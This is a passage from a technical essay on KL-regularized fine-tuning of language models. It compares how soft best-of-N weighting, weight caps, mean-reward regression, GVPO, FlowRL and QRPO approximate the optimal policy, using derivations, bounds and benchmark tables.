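The bound holds at every sample size, and the rewards can be unbounded as long as ρ is finite. It is very loose as a practical estimate. In the running example ρ is 15.7, and the bound is uninformative until N reaches 95, because two averages of such a property can never differ by more than 2. For a success rate, which lies between 0 and 1, the bound is half as large. At N = 256 it limits the shortfall to 0.37, while the true shortfall is 0.008. Still, the bound shows that the probability of any event under π_N approaches its probability under π* at least as fast as 1/N.

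### How fast the KL divergence falls

Verdun and colleagues bound the whole distance between the two policies:

KL(π* ‖ π_N) ≤ log(1 + CV²/N).

CV is the coefficient of variation of the raw weights under π_ref, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean, and CV² equals ρ − 1. The proof is short. Let D(y) be the average weight of a group that contains y and N − 1 random reference responses, so that π_N/π* is the average of 1/D(y). An average of reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of the average, which gives

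KL(π* ‖ π_N) ≤ E_{y∼π*}[ log(1 + (w(y) − 1)/N) ].

Moving the average inside the logarithm can only increase the right-hand side. Since the average of w under π* is ρ, the result is log(1 + CV²/N). *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling* (2015) had already proved upper bounds of order 1/N on this divergence for a broader family of resampling methods.

For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues also derive the bound sinh²(1/(2β))/N, which requires no knowledge of the reference policy. The numerator is 37 at β = 0.2 and about 5,500 at β = 0.1, so the bound loosens quickly as β falls. Their bound on the reward is more informative for small groups. In the running example, it implies that π_8 succeeds at least 28.7% of the time, and the exact rate is 32.3%.

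They also claim that the 1/N rate for the KL divergence is tight, so no better rate is possible in general. A small example shows that this is wrong. In the example, a prompt has a 50% success rate, rewards are 0 or 1, and β = 1, so π* succeeds with probability 0.731. For 0-or-1 rewards, they calculate that the divergence is CV²/N plus terms of order 1/N², and here CV² is 0.214.

| N | Success rate of π_N | Shortfall from π* | Exact KL(π* ‖ π_N) | CV²/N |
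|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.231 | 0.111 | 0.214 |
| 2 | 0.616 | 0.116 | 0.030 | 0.107 |
| 3 | 0.658 | 0.073 | 0.012 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.678 | 0.053 | 0.0066 | 0.053 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 0.025 | 0.0015 | 0.027 |

Going from four responses to eight roughly halves the shortfall in probability but divides the KL divergence by about 4.5. The shortfall falls like 1/N, and the divergence falls like 1/N² because the KL divergence between two nearby distributions is proportional to the square of their difference.

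The calculation expands the probabilities of a correct and a wrong answer in powers of 1/N, but it mistakenly treats a term of order 1/N, which comes from the variance of the group's sum, as order 1/N². Without that term, the two probabilities add up to about 1 − CV²/N instead of 1, and the missing probability appears as a divergence of CV²/N. When the term is restored, the contributions of order 1/N cancel.

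A separate theorem in the same paper has a similar problem. It gives a lower bound of a constant divided by √(N − 1) on the total variation distance between π* and π_N, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. But the bound from Agapiou and colleagues implies that this distance is at most 6ρ/N, which is smaller than any positive constant divided by √(N − 1) once N is large enough. According to the proof, π_N gives every response a lower probability than π* does when N is large. This is impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to one.

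Verdun and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. Phan and colleagues cite the O(1/N) rate, which is still correct as an upper bound, and the expansion in *Uniform Race* supports the 1/N rate for probabilities. The upper bound log(1 + CV²/N) still holds because its proof uses neither of the faulty steps. But it can badly overstate the distance. In the running example at N = 64, the bound is 0.207 and the exact divergence is 0.012, so the error made large groups look worse than they are.

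### Small groups in current training

Many training methods use small groups. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation* (2025) weights each response's fine-tuning loss by an exponential of its advantage, divided by the sum of these exponentials over the group. *SoftmaxGRPO* (Hernandez, Koo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weights in online reinforcement learning, where the model keeps generating new responses. Its groups have eight responses in most experiments and 16 in one.

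Hernandez and colleagues also find that a finite group has its own objective. For 0-or-1 rewards, they show that the expected update raises a prompt's success rate p with a strength that depends on p, β and the group size. This strength is (s_N − p) / (p(1 − p)), where s_N is the success rate of π_N when the current model supplies the group.

With β at 0.2 and groups of unlimited size, the strength is 17.6 for a prompt with a 5% success rate and 1.97 for one with a 50% rate. With groups of eight, it is 5.7 and 1.95. The smaller group size barely changes the strength for the easier prompt but cuts it by about two-thirds for the harder one. Small groups therefore undo much of the emphasis that exponential weighting is meant to place on hard prompts.

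Hernandez and colleagues prove that when rewards have three or more levels, the finite-group update generally isn't the gradient of any single objective. Weighted fine-tuning on responses from a fixed π_ref doesn't have this problem. The sampling distribution doesn't change as the model trains, so the target of the loss is always π_N, however many reward levels there are.

Small groups can still be useful. Hernandez and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with their method reached accuracies of 75.8% on grade-school mathematics and 51.8% on harder mathematics. GRPO, which instead rescales rewards by the group's mean and standard deviation, reached 73.5% and 50.9% with the same checkers. Their method adds clipping and a separate KL penalty, so these accuracies reflect the performance of a practical recipe and don't measure its distance from π*.

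### The reply that N can be raised

A defender of the equivalence can accept the whole derivation and recommend a larger group. π_N approaches π* as N grows, and the corrected rate strengthens this reply. In the running example, a group of 64 achieves more than 99% of the maximum J, although its success rate is still 5.6 percentage points too low. Weighted fine-tuning also generates its responses only once, so a larger group requires extra sampling only once.

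Some prompts would need far larger groups. If the reference policy succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and β is 0.1, π* succeeds about 96% of the time. A group of 64 contains a correct answer only 6% of the time, so π_64 can succeed at most 6% of the time. Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, proves that ordinary importance sampling, with a known normalizer, needs a sample size that grows roughly with the exponential of KL(π* ‖ π_ref). The theorem does not cover self-normalized weights, but the N-fold limit on π_N suggests that they also need larger groups as this divergence grows.

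The value of a larger group also depends on what the developer wants. Phan and colleagues prove that π_N is never further from π_ref than π* is, as measured by KL(π_N ‖ π_ref), and some developers may prefer to stay closer to π_ref. For those who want π* itself, the reply succeeds only if they can generate as many responses as their hardest prompts need.

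## The case for changing the target on purpose

A developer who can't generate that many responses may do better to stop aiming for π*. In the running example, no group of eight responses gives an estimate close to the true normalizer, and a model trained on such estimates learns their errors too. Developers often train toward a different target that they can estimate more reliably. Some cap the weights, and others replace β log Z(x) with the mean reward. Both changes introduce a bias that more training doesn't remove. Defenders of these changes accept the bias in return for steadier training, and some also see the extra caution as an advantage.

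### A cap on the weight is a cap on the reward

A weight cap replaces exp(r/β) with the smaller of exp(r/β) and some constant C. A positive weight corresponds to an implicit reward of β times its logarithm, so capping the weight at C is the same as capping the reward at β log C. With β = 0.2 and C = 20, any reward above 0.599 is treated as 0.599. On the prompt with a 5% success rate, the cap lowers the target's success probability from 0.887 to 0.513.

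If rewards are 0 or 1, a binding cap has the same effect as a larger β, in this case 0.334. With more reward levels, the cap also removes differences between good responses. Rewards of 0.7 and 1 are both above 0.599, where the cap takes effect, so they get the same weight, while exact weights would favor the better response by 4.5 to 1.

*Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization* (2018) treats choosing a cap as a tradeoff between bias and variance. With no cap, the estimate is unbiased but may have infinite variance. Lowering the cap reduces the variance and adds bias, until at a cap of zero the estimate is always zero. In weighted fine-tuning, a cap below the smallest weight makes all the weights equal, so the target becomes the reference policy.

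Under exact weighting, subtracting a baseline (a constant) from all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change the target, because the constant cancels. With a cap, it no longer cancels. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.05 before capping at 20 leaves a correct answer with a weight of 20 but lowers a wrong answer's weight from 1 to 0.78, so the target's success rate rises to 0.575. Subtracting β log Z, which is 0.425, would reduce the correct answer's weight to 17.7, below the cap, so the cap would have no effect and the target would be π*. A cap of 20 therefore doesn't define a target unless the developer also states the baseline.

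The cap in advantage-weighted regression has this property. Peng and colleagues added it because occasional huge weights made the gradients explode. They set β to 0.05 and the cap to 20, so every action whose return is more than 0.15 above the expected return gets the same weight. The cap may be another reason why subtracting the expected return mattered so much in their experiments. Without the subtraction, any return above 0.15 would reach the cap, so on tasks where returns run into the thousands, good and mediocre actions would get the same weight.

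### Caps that loosen as the sample grows

A fixed cap on the weights leaves a bias that does not shrink as the sample grows. In *Truncated Importance Sampling*, Ionides (2008) instead lets the cap rise with the sample size. With n samples and a threshold τ_n, the variance of the capped estimate is at most τ_n/n times the average of f² under the target, where f is the quantity whose average is being estimated. The bias disappears as τ_n goes to infinity. Any threshold that grows without limit, but more slowly than n, therefore gives an estimate that converges to the true value, even when the variance of the uncapped estimate is infinite.

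Ionides recommends a threshold of √n. If the weights have a heavy tail, the heavier the tail, the higher the best threshold. This is because when much of the true average comes from very large weights, cutting them off adds more error through bias than it removes by reducing variance.

If we know the normalizer in the running example, we have the exact weights, 17.7 and 0.12, and can compute how well the method estimates the success rate of π*.

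| Samples | Cap | Average capped estimate (truth: 0.887) | Mean squared error, capped | Mean squared error, uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 256 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.055 | 0.058 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.887 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The cap helps most with groups of 16 samples, where the estimate is poor with or without it. But averaging over many groups removes variance, not bias, so a developer who trained on thousands of groups of 16 would be better off without the cap, even though it improves the estimate from each group.

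*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives the version of this rule for self-normalized weights, which caps each raw weight at √N times the group's average. For groups of 64, the cap lowers the training target's success rate from 0.830 to 0.685. It also makes the estimate from a single group worse, since the squared bias alone is 0.041, while the total mean squared error without the cap is 0.035. Self-normalized weights cannot exceed 1, which already prevents the worst extremes.

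Vehtari and colleagues developed a gentler correction because truncation biases the largest weights downward:

1. Take the largest weights, numbering N/5 or 3√N, whichever is smaller.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to them. This is a standard model for the upper tail of a distribution, with a shape parameter k that measures how heavy the tail is.
3. Replace each of these weights with the value the fitted distribution predicts for its rank, but never with more than the largest raw weight.

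The largest weights keep their order instead of all being cut to the same value. In simulations by Vehtari and colleagues, this gave a lower mean squared error than both plain and truncated importance sampling. A high fitted k is also a sign that the estimate may be unreliable. When k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and above about 0.7 they found that convergence was too slow to be practical.

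Smoothing needs more samples than most groups contain. With 16 responses, the fit would use about three weights. The method stabilizes k in small samples by pulling it toward 0.5 as strongly as ten observations would, so the fitted shape would depend mostly on that assumption. Rewards of 0 or 1 also produce only two distinct weights, which leaves no tail to fit.

A fixed cap on the weights is better suited to large samples scored by a reward model with no upper limit. Suppose the chance of a score above some level falls exponentially, and scores that pass the level exceed it by s on average. The weights exp(r/β) then have a Pareto tail with shape parameter k = s/β. Their variance is infinite when β is 2s or less. When β is s or less, Z(x) is also infinite, so π* does not exist, but a fixed cap would still define a usable target.

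### Caps on policy ratios

Reinforcement learning papers also describe capped importance weights, but the capped quantity is usually different. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) truncates the ratio π_θ/π_old, which corrects for the difference between the current model and π_old, the slightly outdated copy that generated the responses. The paper's method improved accuracy on competition mathematics by up to six percentage points over DAPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

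At the start of each round the two models are identical, so every ratio is 1 and a cap above 1 has no effect. The cap matters only if the new model moves far enough before the next batch of responses, and the ratios return to 1 if training settles down. A cap on exp(r/β) applies throughout training because the reward of a stored response doesn't change. So a ratio cap mainly limits how much a model learns from outdated data, while a reward-weight cap changes the target policy.

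### Replacing the normalizer with the mean reward

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a different approximation to train its models Kimi K1.5 and K2. Its loss is a regression on log-probabilities. For π*, the logarithm of π*/π_ref is (r − β log Z)/β, so a model could learn π* by fitting that number for each sampled response. Moonshot AI's version substitutes the mean reward under the reference policy, r̄(x), for the unknown β log Z(x):

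L(π) = E_{y∼π_ref}[ ½ ( log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x,y) − r̄(x))/β )² ]

Training repeats this in rounds, with the previous round's final model as the new π_ref. Xu, Lu and colleagues derive the target of a single round in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*.

The mean reward is never larger than β log Z, and the two are nearly equal when β is large. When β is small they can be far apart. In the running example, r̄ is 0.05 and β log Z is 0.425. The loss asks the log-probability of a correct answer to rise by 4.75 and that of a wrong answer to fall by 0.25. No policy can do both, because the resulting probabilities would add up to 6.5. The regression has to compromise, and its solution satisfies

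log(π/π_ref) + (λ/β²)(π/π_ref) = (r − r̄)/β,

where the constant λ ≥ 0 makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for π gives

π = π_ref exp( (r − r̄)/β − W( (λ/β²) exp((r − r̄)/β) ) ).

W is the Lambert W function, the inverse of w·e^w. In π*, every response to a prompt has the same normalizer, but here W makes the correction larger for responses with higher rewards. In the running example, λ is 0.0133, and the correction is 2.67 for a correct answer and 0.21 for a wrong one. This target's success rate is 0.400, less than half that of π*.

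Xu and colleagues also prove that this policy is the exact solution of another problem. It maximizes

E_{y∼π}[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (λ/(2β)) χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over reference responses. Squaring makes it far more sensitive than KL divergence to a response whose probability rises many times over. The coefficient λ/(2β) is 0.033 in the running example. π* would have a chi-squared divergence of 14.7 and pay a penalty of 0.49 for it, more than its whole value under J. The policy that succeeds 40% of the time pays only 0.086.

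### Why low success rates make the update cautious

The regression weights each squared error by how often the reference policy produces the response. If only 5% of responses are correct, missing the target on them adds little to the loss, and the fit depends mostly on the wrong ones. But a wrong answer to a hard prompt earns close to the average reward, so the regression target lowers its probability only slightly. Xu and colleagues show that, for small β, a wrong answer keeps about e^(−p/β) of its probability, where p is the success rate. Under π* it keeps about e^(−1/β)/p, which is usually far smaller. The two fractions get closer as the model improves and p rises.

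The mean reward is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues estimate the missing constant for each response from the rest of its group. For a wrong answer in a group of eight, the other seven usually include at most one correct answer. With the exact loss, the target change in log-probability is 0 if there is none and −3.1 if there is one, while the right value is −2.1. With the mean-reward loss, it is 0 or −0.7, while the right value is −0.25. At β = 0.05, the same two groups would give 0 or −18 with the exact loss, and 0 or −2.9 with the mean-reward loss.

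According to the analysis, the exact loss has a larger estimation error than the mean-reward loss when the group size is below roughly 1/p, or about 20 responses in the running example. With enough responses, the exact loss improves the model faster. One ideal round would cut the failure rate from 95% to 11%, while the mean-reward loss would cut it to 60%.

### The mathematics experiments

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem in each round. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and averaged the scores over 32 attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with β = 0.005 for the 7-billion-parameter model and β = 0.1 for the 30-billion-parameter model. GSPO is a version of GRPO that clips ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens, and the on-policy method generates new responses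 for every update.

| Method | 7B, 2024 | 7B, 2025 | 30B, 2024 | 30B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 17.1 | 10.5 | 36.6 | 27.9 |
| GSPO | 15.5 | 12.0 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| On-policy gradient | 18.7 | 18.3 | – | – |
| Mean-reward regression | 19.7 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 37.2 |

The mean-reward method clearly beats GRPO on both models and is about level with GSPO on the larger model. Its small lead over the on-policy gradient on the smaller model depends on β. At β = 0.01 it averaged 17.6, below the on-policy average of 18.5. However, it trained about 4.6 times as fast as the on-policy method because it generated responses in larger batches.

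The same regression with an estimate of the exact normalizer was highly unstable on the 7B model and could collapse even with a much larger β. This is unsurprising given the size of the changes in log-probability it targets. The experiments used rewards of +1 and −1. If one of the other 15 responses is correct and β is 0.005, the target for a wrong answer's log-probability is a fall of 397 under the exact loss, compared with 27 under the mean-reward loss.

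This is good evidence that a biased target can work better than a poor estimate of the exact one. It doesn't show that the trained models reached the policy in the theorem. Each round used its responses only once, so the regression probably stopped well short of its minimum. The loss also divided each response's error by its length, which changes the balance between long and short responses. But the measured changes in probability followed the predicted pattern. The largest reductions were smaller than with the exact normalizer, and they grew as accuracy improved.

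### Staying closer to the reference policy

The bias of a finite group also has defenders, who can point to the bound that Phan and colleagues proved:

KL(π_N ‖ π_ref) ≤ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) for every N.

In the running example, the divergence from the reference policy is 0.37 for groups of eight, 2.04 for groups of 64 and 2.31 for π*. The theorem holds even for unbounded rewards, as long as the divergence for π* is finite. An earlier bound from Aminian and colleagues assumes rewards in a fixed range. For this prompt, that bound approaches 5 as N grows, which is more than twice the divergence of π*.

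For a given response, let w be the ratio π*/π_ref and g the ratio π_N/π_ref. g rises with w, but less than proportionally, because a large weight also increases the denominator it is divided by. Both ratios average 1 over reference responses, so g must be above w for poor responses and below it for good ones. The two are equal at some value a, and g always lies between w and a. For groups of eight, the ratio for a correct answer falls from 17.7 to 6.5, and the ratio for a wrong answer rises from 0.12 to 0.71. Phan and colleagues show that pulling values toward a common point like this, without changing their average, cannot increase the average of any convex function. KL divergence from π_ref is the average of the convex function w log w, so it cannot be larger for π_N than for π*.

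The same argument covers weight caps and the mean-reward loss, because in both cases the new ratio rises with w but never more than proportionally. All three targets are therefore at least as close to the reference policy as π* is, and none has a higher expected reward than π*.

### What the stated β no longer means

A developer who wants to stay closer to the reference policy can choose a larger β. The objection to these methods is that they add regularization nobody chose, in an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. The next table shows the target's success rate for prompts of different difficulty, all with a stated β of 0.2. The number in parentheses is the β at which the KL-regularized optimum would equal the target.

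| Reference success rate | π* | Cap of 20 | Cap of 20 after subtracting the mean | Mean-reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.600 | 0.168 (0.33) | 0.175 (0.33) | 0.160 (0.34) |
| 5% | 0.887 | 0.513 (0.33) | 0.575 (0.31) | 0.400 (0.39) |
| 20% | 0.974 | 0.833 (0.33) | 0.931 (0.25) | 0.761 (0.39) |
| 50% | 0.993 | 0.952 (0.33) | 0.993 (0.20) | 0.962 (0.31) |

A cap on the raw weight is at least consistent across prompts when rewards are 0 or 1. But with a cap of 20, every β below 0.334 gives exactly the same target, so lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 to get a higher reward has no effect. The same change would raise the success rate on the 5% prompt from 0.400 to 0.567 with the mean-reward loss, and from 0.887 to above 0.999 under π*. With either the cap or the mean-reward loss, a paper that reports only β leaves out much of what determines the target.

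The variation in β between prompts is also inefficient in principle, because using the same β everywhere gives the highest average reward for a given average KL divergence. The loss can be very small, though. For one prompt with a 5% success rate and one with 50%, the mean-reward target succeeds 68.1% of the time on average, and a common β of 0.375 would give 68.3% at the same total divergence. The misleading stated β is therefore a stronger objection than the inefficiency. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to each prompt's success rate, which would at least make the variation deliberate, but they leave this to future work.

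### When caution helps

Exponential weights magnify errors in the reward. At β = 0.2, a response that the reward model overrates by 0.5 gets about 12 times the weight it should. If overrated responses are rare, a cautious target can protect against them better than a larger β would.

Suppose one response in 1,000 to the 5% prompt is wrong but scores 2 because it contains a flaw that the reward model mistakenly rewards. Its raw weight is about 22,000.

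| Target | Correct | Flawed | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.949 |
| π*, β = 0.2 | 0.244 | 0.725 | 0.031 |
| π*, β = 0.334 | 0.426 | 0.170 | 0.404 |
| Cap of 20 | 0.508 | 0.010 | 0.482 |
| Mean-reward loss | 0.390 | 0.020 | 0.590 |
| Soft best-of-N, N = 8 | 0.321 | 0.008 | 0.671 |

Here π* produces the flawed response most of the time, but it is still the optimum because J uses the reward model's score without correcting its errors. A larger β helps, but the flawed response is still far more common than under any of the three altered targets. The altered targets work better because an extreme score raises a response's probability much less. With a cap of 20, no response can become more than 20 times as likely, and with groups of eight the limit is 8 times. The mean-reward loss has no fixed limit, but for a rare response the factor grows roughly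 in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. For this purpose, the capped target is better than π* in every respect the developer cares about.

The protection depends on the flaw being rare and having an extreme score. If a flawed answer gets the same score as a correct one, every target in the table raises both by the same factor. If an automatic checker scores the answers reliably, there is little to protect against, and the only argument left for caution is that it makes training more stable.

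A developer can also add this kind of protection deliberately. Xu and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' chi-squared preference optimization (2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in what it has learned about human preferences. For rewards between 0 and 1, the mixed penalty lets any response's probability grow by a factor of at most roughly 1 + 1/β, while the general limit with KL alone is about e^(1/β). At β = 0.2, these limits are 6 and 148. The developer sets the penalty's strength directly, whereas in the mean-reward loss it depends on each prompt's rewards.

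## The case for losses that never estimate the normalizer

Caps and the mean-reward loss change the target because β log Z(x) is hard to estimate. A developer can instead choose a loss in which that term cancels or has a known value. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The log-ratio ℓ(y) = log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) is easy to compute for the model in training. Only the log normalizer is hard to compute, and it is the same for every response to a prompt.

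### Subtracting one response from another

Subtracting one response's equation from another's cancels β log Z(x), so under π* the difference between two rewards is β times the difference between their log-ratios. In the running example, a correct and a wrong answer differ in reward by 1, so at β = 0.2 their log-ratios must differ by 5. This multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 148.4 and raises the success rate from 0.05 to 0.887. Nobody has to compute Z, because a model's probabilities always sum to one.

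REBEL, a 2024 method, fits these differences by squared error. The better-known direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from choices between two responses. It assumes that people prefer y_1 to y_2 with probability σ(r(y_1) − r(y_2)), where σ is the logistic function. DPO replaces the reward difference with β(ℓ(y_1) − ℓ(y_2)) and maximizes the likelihood of the recorded choices.

DPO reaches π* only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, under which people prefer the correct answer 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1. If an automatic checker chooses instead, the correct answer always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the gap between the log-ratios grows, so training can push the probability of a correct answer past 0.887, its value under π*.

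### Weights that sum to zero

Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO) extends the subtraction to a group of k responses. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GVPO++*, give its loss for one prompt as

L = ½ Σ_i [ (r_i − r̄) − β(ℓ_i − ℓ̄) ]²,

where r̄ and ℓ̄ are the group's averages. The gradient is −β Σ_i w_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), and w_i is the expression in square brackets. These weights sum to zero, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect, and β log Z(x) is such a constant.

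The loss is proportional to the variance of r − βℓ within the group, where ℓ = log(π_θ/π_ref). Averaged over all groups, it is zero only if r − βℓ is the same for every response, which makes π_θ proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). π* is proportional to the same expression, and both policies sum to one, so they are equal. The proof needs no importance weights and works for any sampling policy that can produce every response π_ref can.

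A finite group doesn't shift this target. The squared deviations from a group's mean add up, on average, to k − 1 times the true variance, so the minimizer is the same for every group size of at least two. With groups of eight, GVPO's target is still a success rate of 0.887 in the running example, compared with 0.323 for self-normalized weights. If all eight answers are wrong and their log-ratios are equal, GVPO gives each a weight of zero instead of training the model to imitate them. Moonshot AI's mean-reward loss has almost the same form but doesn't subtract ℓ̄, which lowers its target to 0.400.

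Zhang and colleagues used GVPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with five responses per problem and β = 0.1. The model averaged 52.0% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.7% for GRPO and 49.3% for GSPO, the best of the eight alternatives. The advantage may be smaller than this, because on a 1.5-billion-parameter model GVPO led GRPO by an average of only 1.2 points over ten random seeds, about as much as scores on a single benchmark typically varied between seeds. The algorithm replaces π_ref with the latest model at every step, so its target moves during training.

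Their ablations show how much the exact form matters. With β = 1, and up to a constant, the loss is half of

Var(log π_θ) − 2 Cov(log π_θ, log π_ref) − 2 Cov(log π_θ, r).

Removing either of the first two terms reduced the score on every benchmark to zero. Without the variance term, the loss is linear in log π_θ and has no minimum. Without the covariance with log π_ref, the target is proportional to exp(r) alone, so a fluent wrong answer is no more likely than a random string with the same reward.

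The 2026 paper also extends GVPO to distillation, in which a small model, π_θ, learns to match a larger teacher, π_t. The loss becomes the variance of f log(π_θ/π_t), where f is any positive weight that depends on the response. If this variance is zero, log(π_θ/π_t) equals c/f for some constant c. A nonzero c would make every response more likely than under the teacher, or every response less likely, and the probabilities couldn't sum to one. So c must be zero, and the small model matches the teacher for any choice of f.

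Zhang and colleagues chose an f that decreases with length, because ordinary policy-gradient distillation produced shorter and shorter responses. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, a 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 36.0% with GVPO and 24.8% with policy-gradient distillation. Part of the improvement probably comes from the length weighting, since GVPO generally did worse with little or none of it.

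### Learning the normalizer

A small network can also learn Z(x) alongside the policy. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, build on FlowRL, a method that minimizes

( log Z_φ(x) + ℓ(y) − r(x,y)/β )²,

where Z_φ(x) is the network's prediction from the prompt. If the loss reaches zero on every possible response, the policy is π* and the prediction is the true normalizer.

Before then, the prediction contains something else. Kim and colleagues use the model that generated the latest responses, π_old, as the reference policy. They show that the best prediction for the current model satisfies

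β log Z_φ(x) = p + β KL(π_old ‖ π_θ),

where p is the success rate of π_old. The model changes so little between batches that the last term averaged less than 0.004, so the network effectively predicts the success rate. They used these predictions to pick problems that the model would solve about half the time, and also replayed some correct answers. With both additions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.5% for FlowRL and 37.2% for GRPO. A competing way of selecting problems also reached 40.1%, but it generated four times as many responses.

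The same result implies that each update stops far short of its target. At their β of 0.05, a prompt with a 5% success rate has a true β log Z of 0.85, while the network would predict about 0.05. This gap doesn't bias the target if the network keeps up with the policy, because its best prediction is then the average of r/β − ℓ, which GVPO computes directly from each group. When Kim and colleagues replaced the network in FlowRL with the group average, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned faster and scored higher. A learned normalizer may therefore be more useful for choosing prompts than for training on them.

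### Rewards with a known normalizer

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, change the reward so that they can calculate Z exactly. The normalizer is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses, so it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. They replace each reward with its quantile q, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, q is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards looked like. The normalizer is then the same for every prompt:

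Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

Matrenok and colleagues' method, QRPO, minimizes (q − β log Z − βℓ)². This loss needs only one response at a time. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so the target raises the probability of the top 23% of reference responses and lowers the rest. No response becomes more than about 10 times as likely as it was under the reference model. Matrenok and colleagues interpret the target as approximately best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1, which is 11 here.

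The quantile still has to be estimated, but that is much easier than estimating Z. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and β is 0.1, a usable estimate of Z takes more than 10^40 responses. With ten reference responses, the standard error of a quantile estimate is at most 0.16. The estimate is also unbiased and enters the gradient linearly, so its errors average out over many examples. Even a single reference response can work, although every estimated quantile is then 0 or 1.

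Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method for their chat comparison. The first four columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length. The last column shows the average percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems. SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for length instead of comparing with π_ref.

| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | Llama 8B, LeetCode |
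|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO ranks first or ties for first in every column, using just one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. But it is designed to reach the optimum for the reward's quantile, while REBEL is designed to reach the optimum for the original reward.

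These two optima can differ greatly. In the running example, 95% of reference responses score no higher than a wrong answer, so a wrong answer has a quantile of 0.95 and a correct one has a quantile of 1. The difference in reward shrinks from 1 to 0.05, and the optimal success rate falls from 0.887 to 0.063. With any 0-or-1 reward, the difference in quantiles equals the reference success rate, so the incentive is weakest on the hardest prompts. The formula for Z also fails because the quantiles are no longer uniform. Matrenok and colleagues give a version for rewards with few possible values, but it estimates Z by counting how often each value occurs, which brings back the original problem.

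### What the samples leave undetermined

Losses based on differences have another weakness when the data are limited. Suppose a prompt has one correct and one wrong response in the dataset. Under π*, their log-ratios are 2.9 and −2.1. Log-ratios of −10 and −15 have the same difference, so they also give a loss of zero, but both responses have become extremely unlikely. Their probability has moved to responses that nobody sampled or scored. GVPO has the same weakness, because lowering all the log-ratios in a group equally doesn't change its loss.

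Falling probabilities aren't always a sign of failure. In the running example, the average log-ratio of reference responses under π* is −1.87 because most of them are wrong. QRPO also specifies how far each probability should fall, so it doesn't allow an unlimited shared decline. With a small β, though, this fall is enormous. At β = 0.0003, where Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results, a response of median quality should become e^1,659 times less likely. They found that such training relies on the model to generalize toward better responses. With small β, models improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply.

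Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove a guarantee for minimizing GVPO's kind of loss on finite data, but it requires the data to cover every policy the model could represent. If they add a small constant δ to every weight, which is equivalent to adding some ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled responses, the data need to cover only the policy the result is compared with. The constant also shifts the target, whose success rate in the running example falls from 0.887 to 0.783 when δ = 0.01. In their theorem, δ shrinks as the number of prompts grows, so this shift eventually disappears.

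The samples also matter when the model can't represent π*. For the earlier model that picks the two words of a greeting independently, GVPO's best fit on samples from π_ref has a J of 0.646, between the forward-KL fit (0.566) and the reverse-KL fit (0.798). If the samples instead contained English and German words equally often, neither word alone would predict the reward, so the best fit would be π_ref.

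### Biased KL gradients in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient training can miss π* too. It doesn't need Z(x), but it does need the gradient of the KL penalty, and common implementations get that gradient wrong. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two estimates that programs calculate for each token from the ratio ρ = π_ref/π_θ:

K1 = −log ρ
K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

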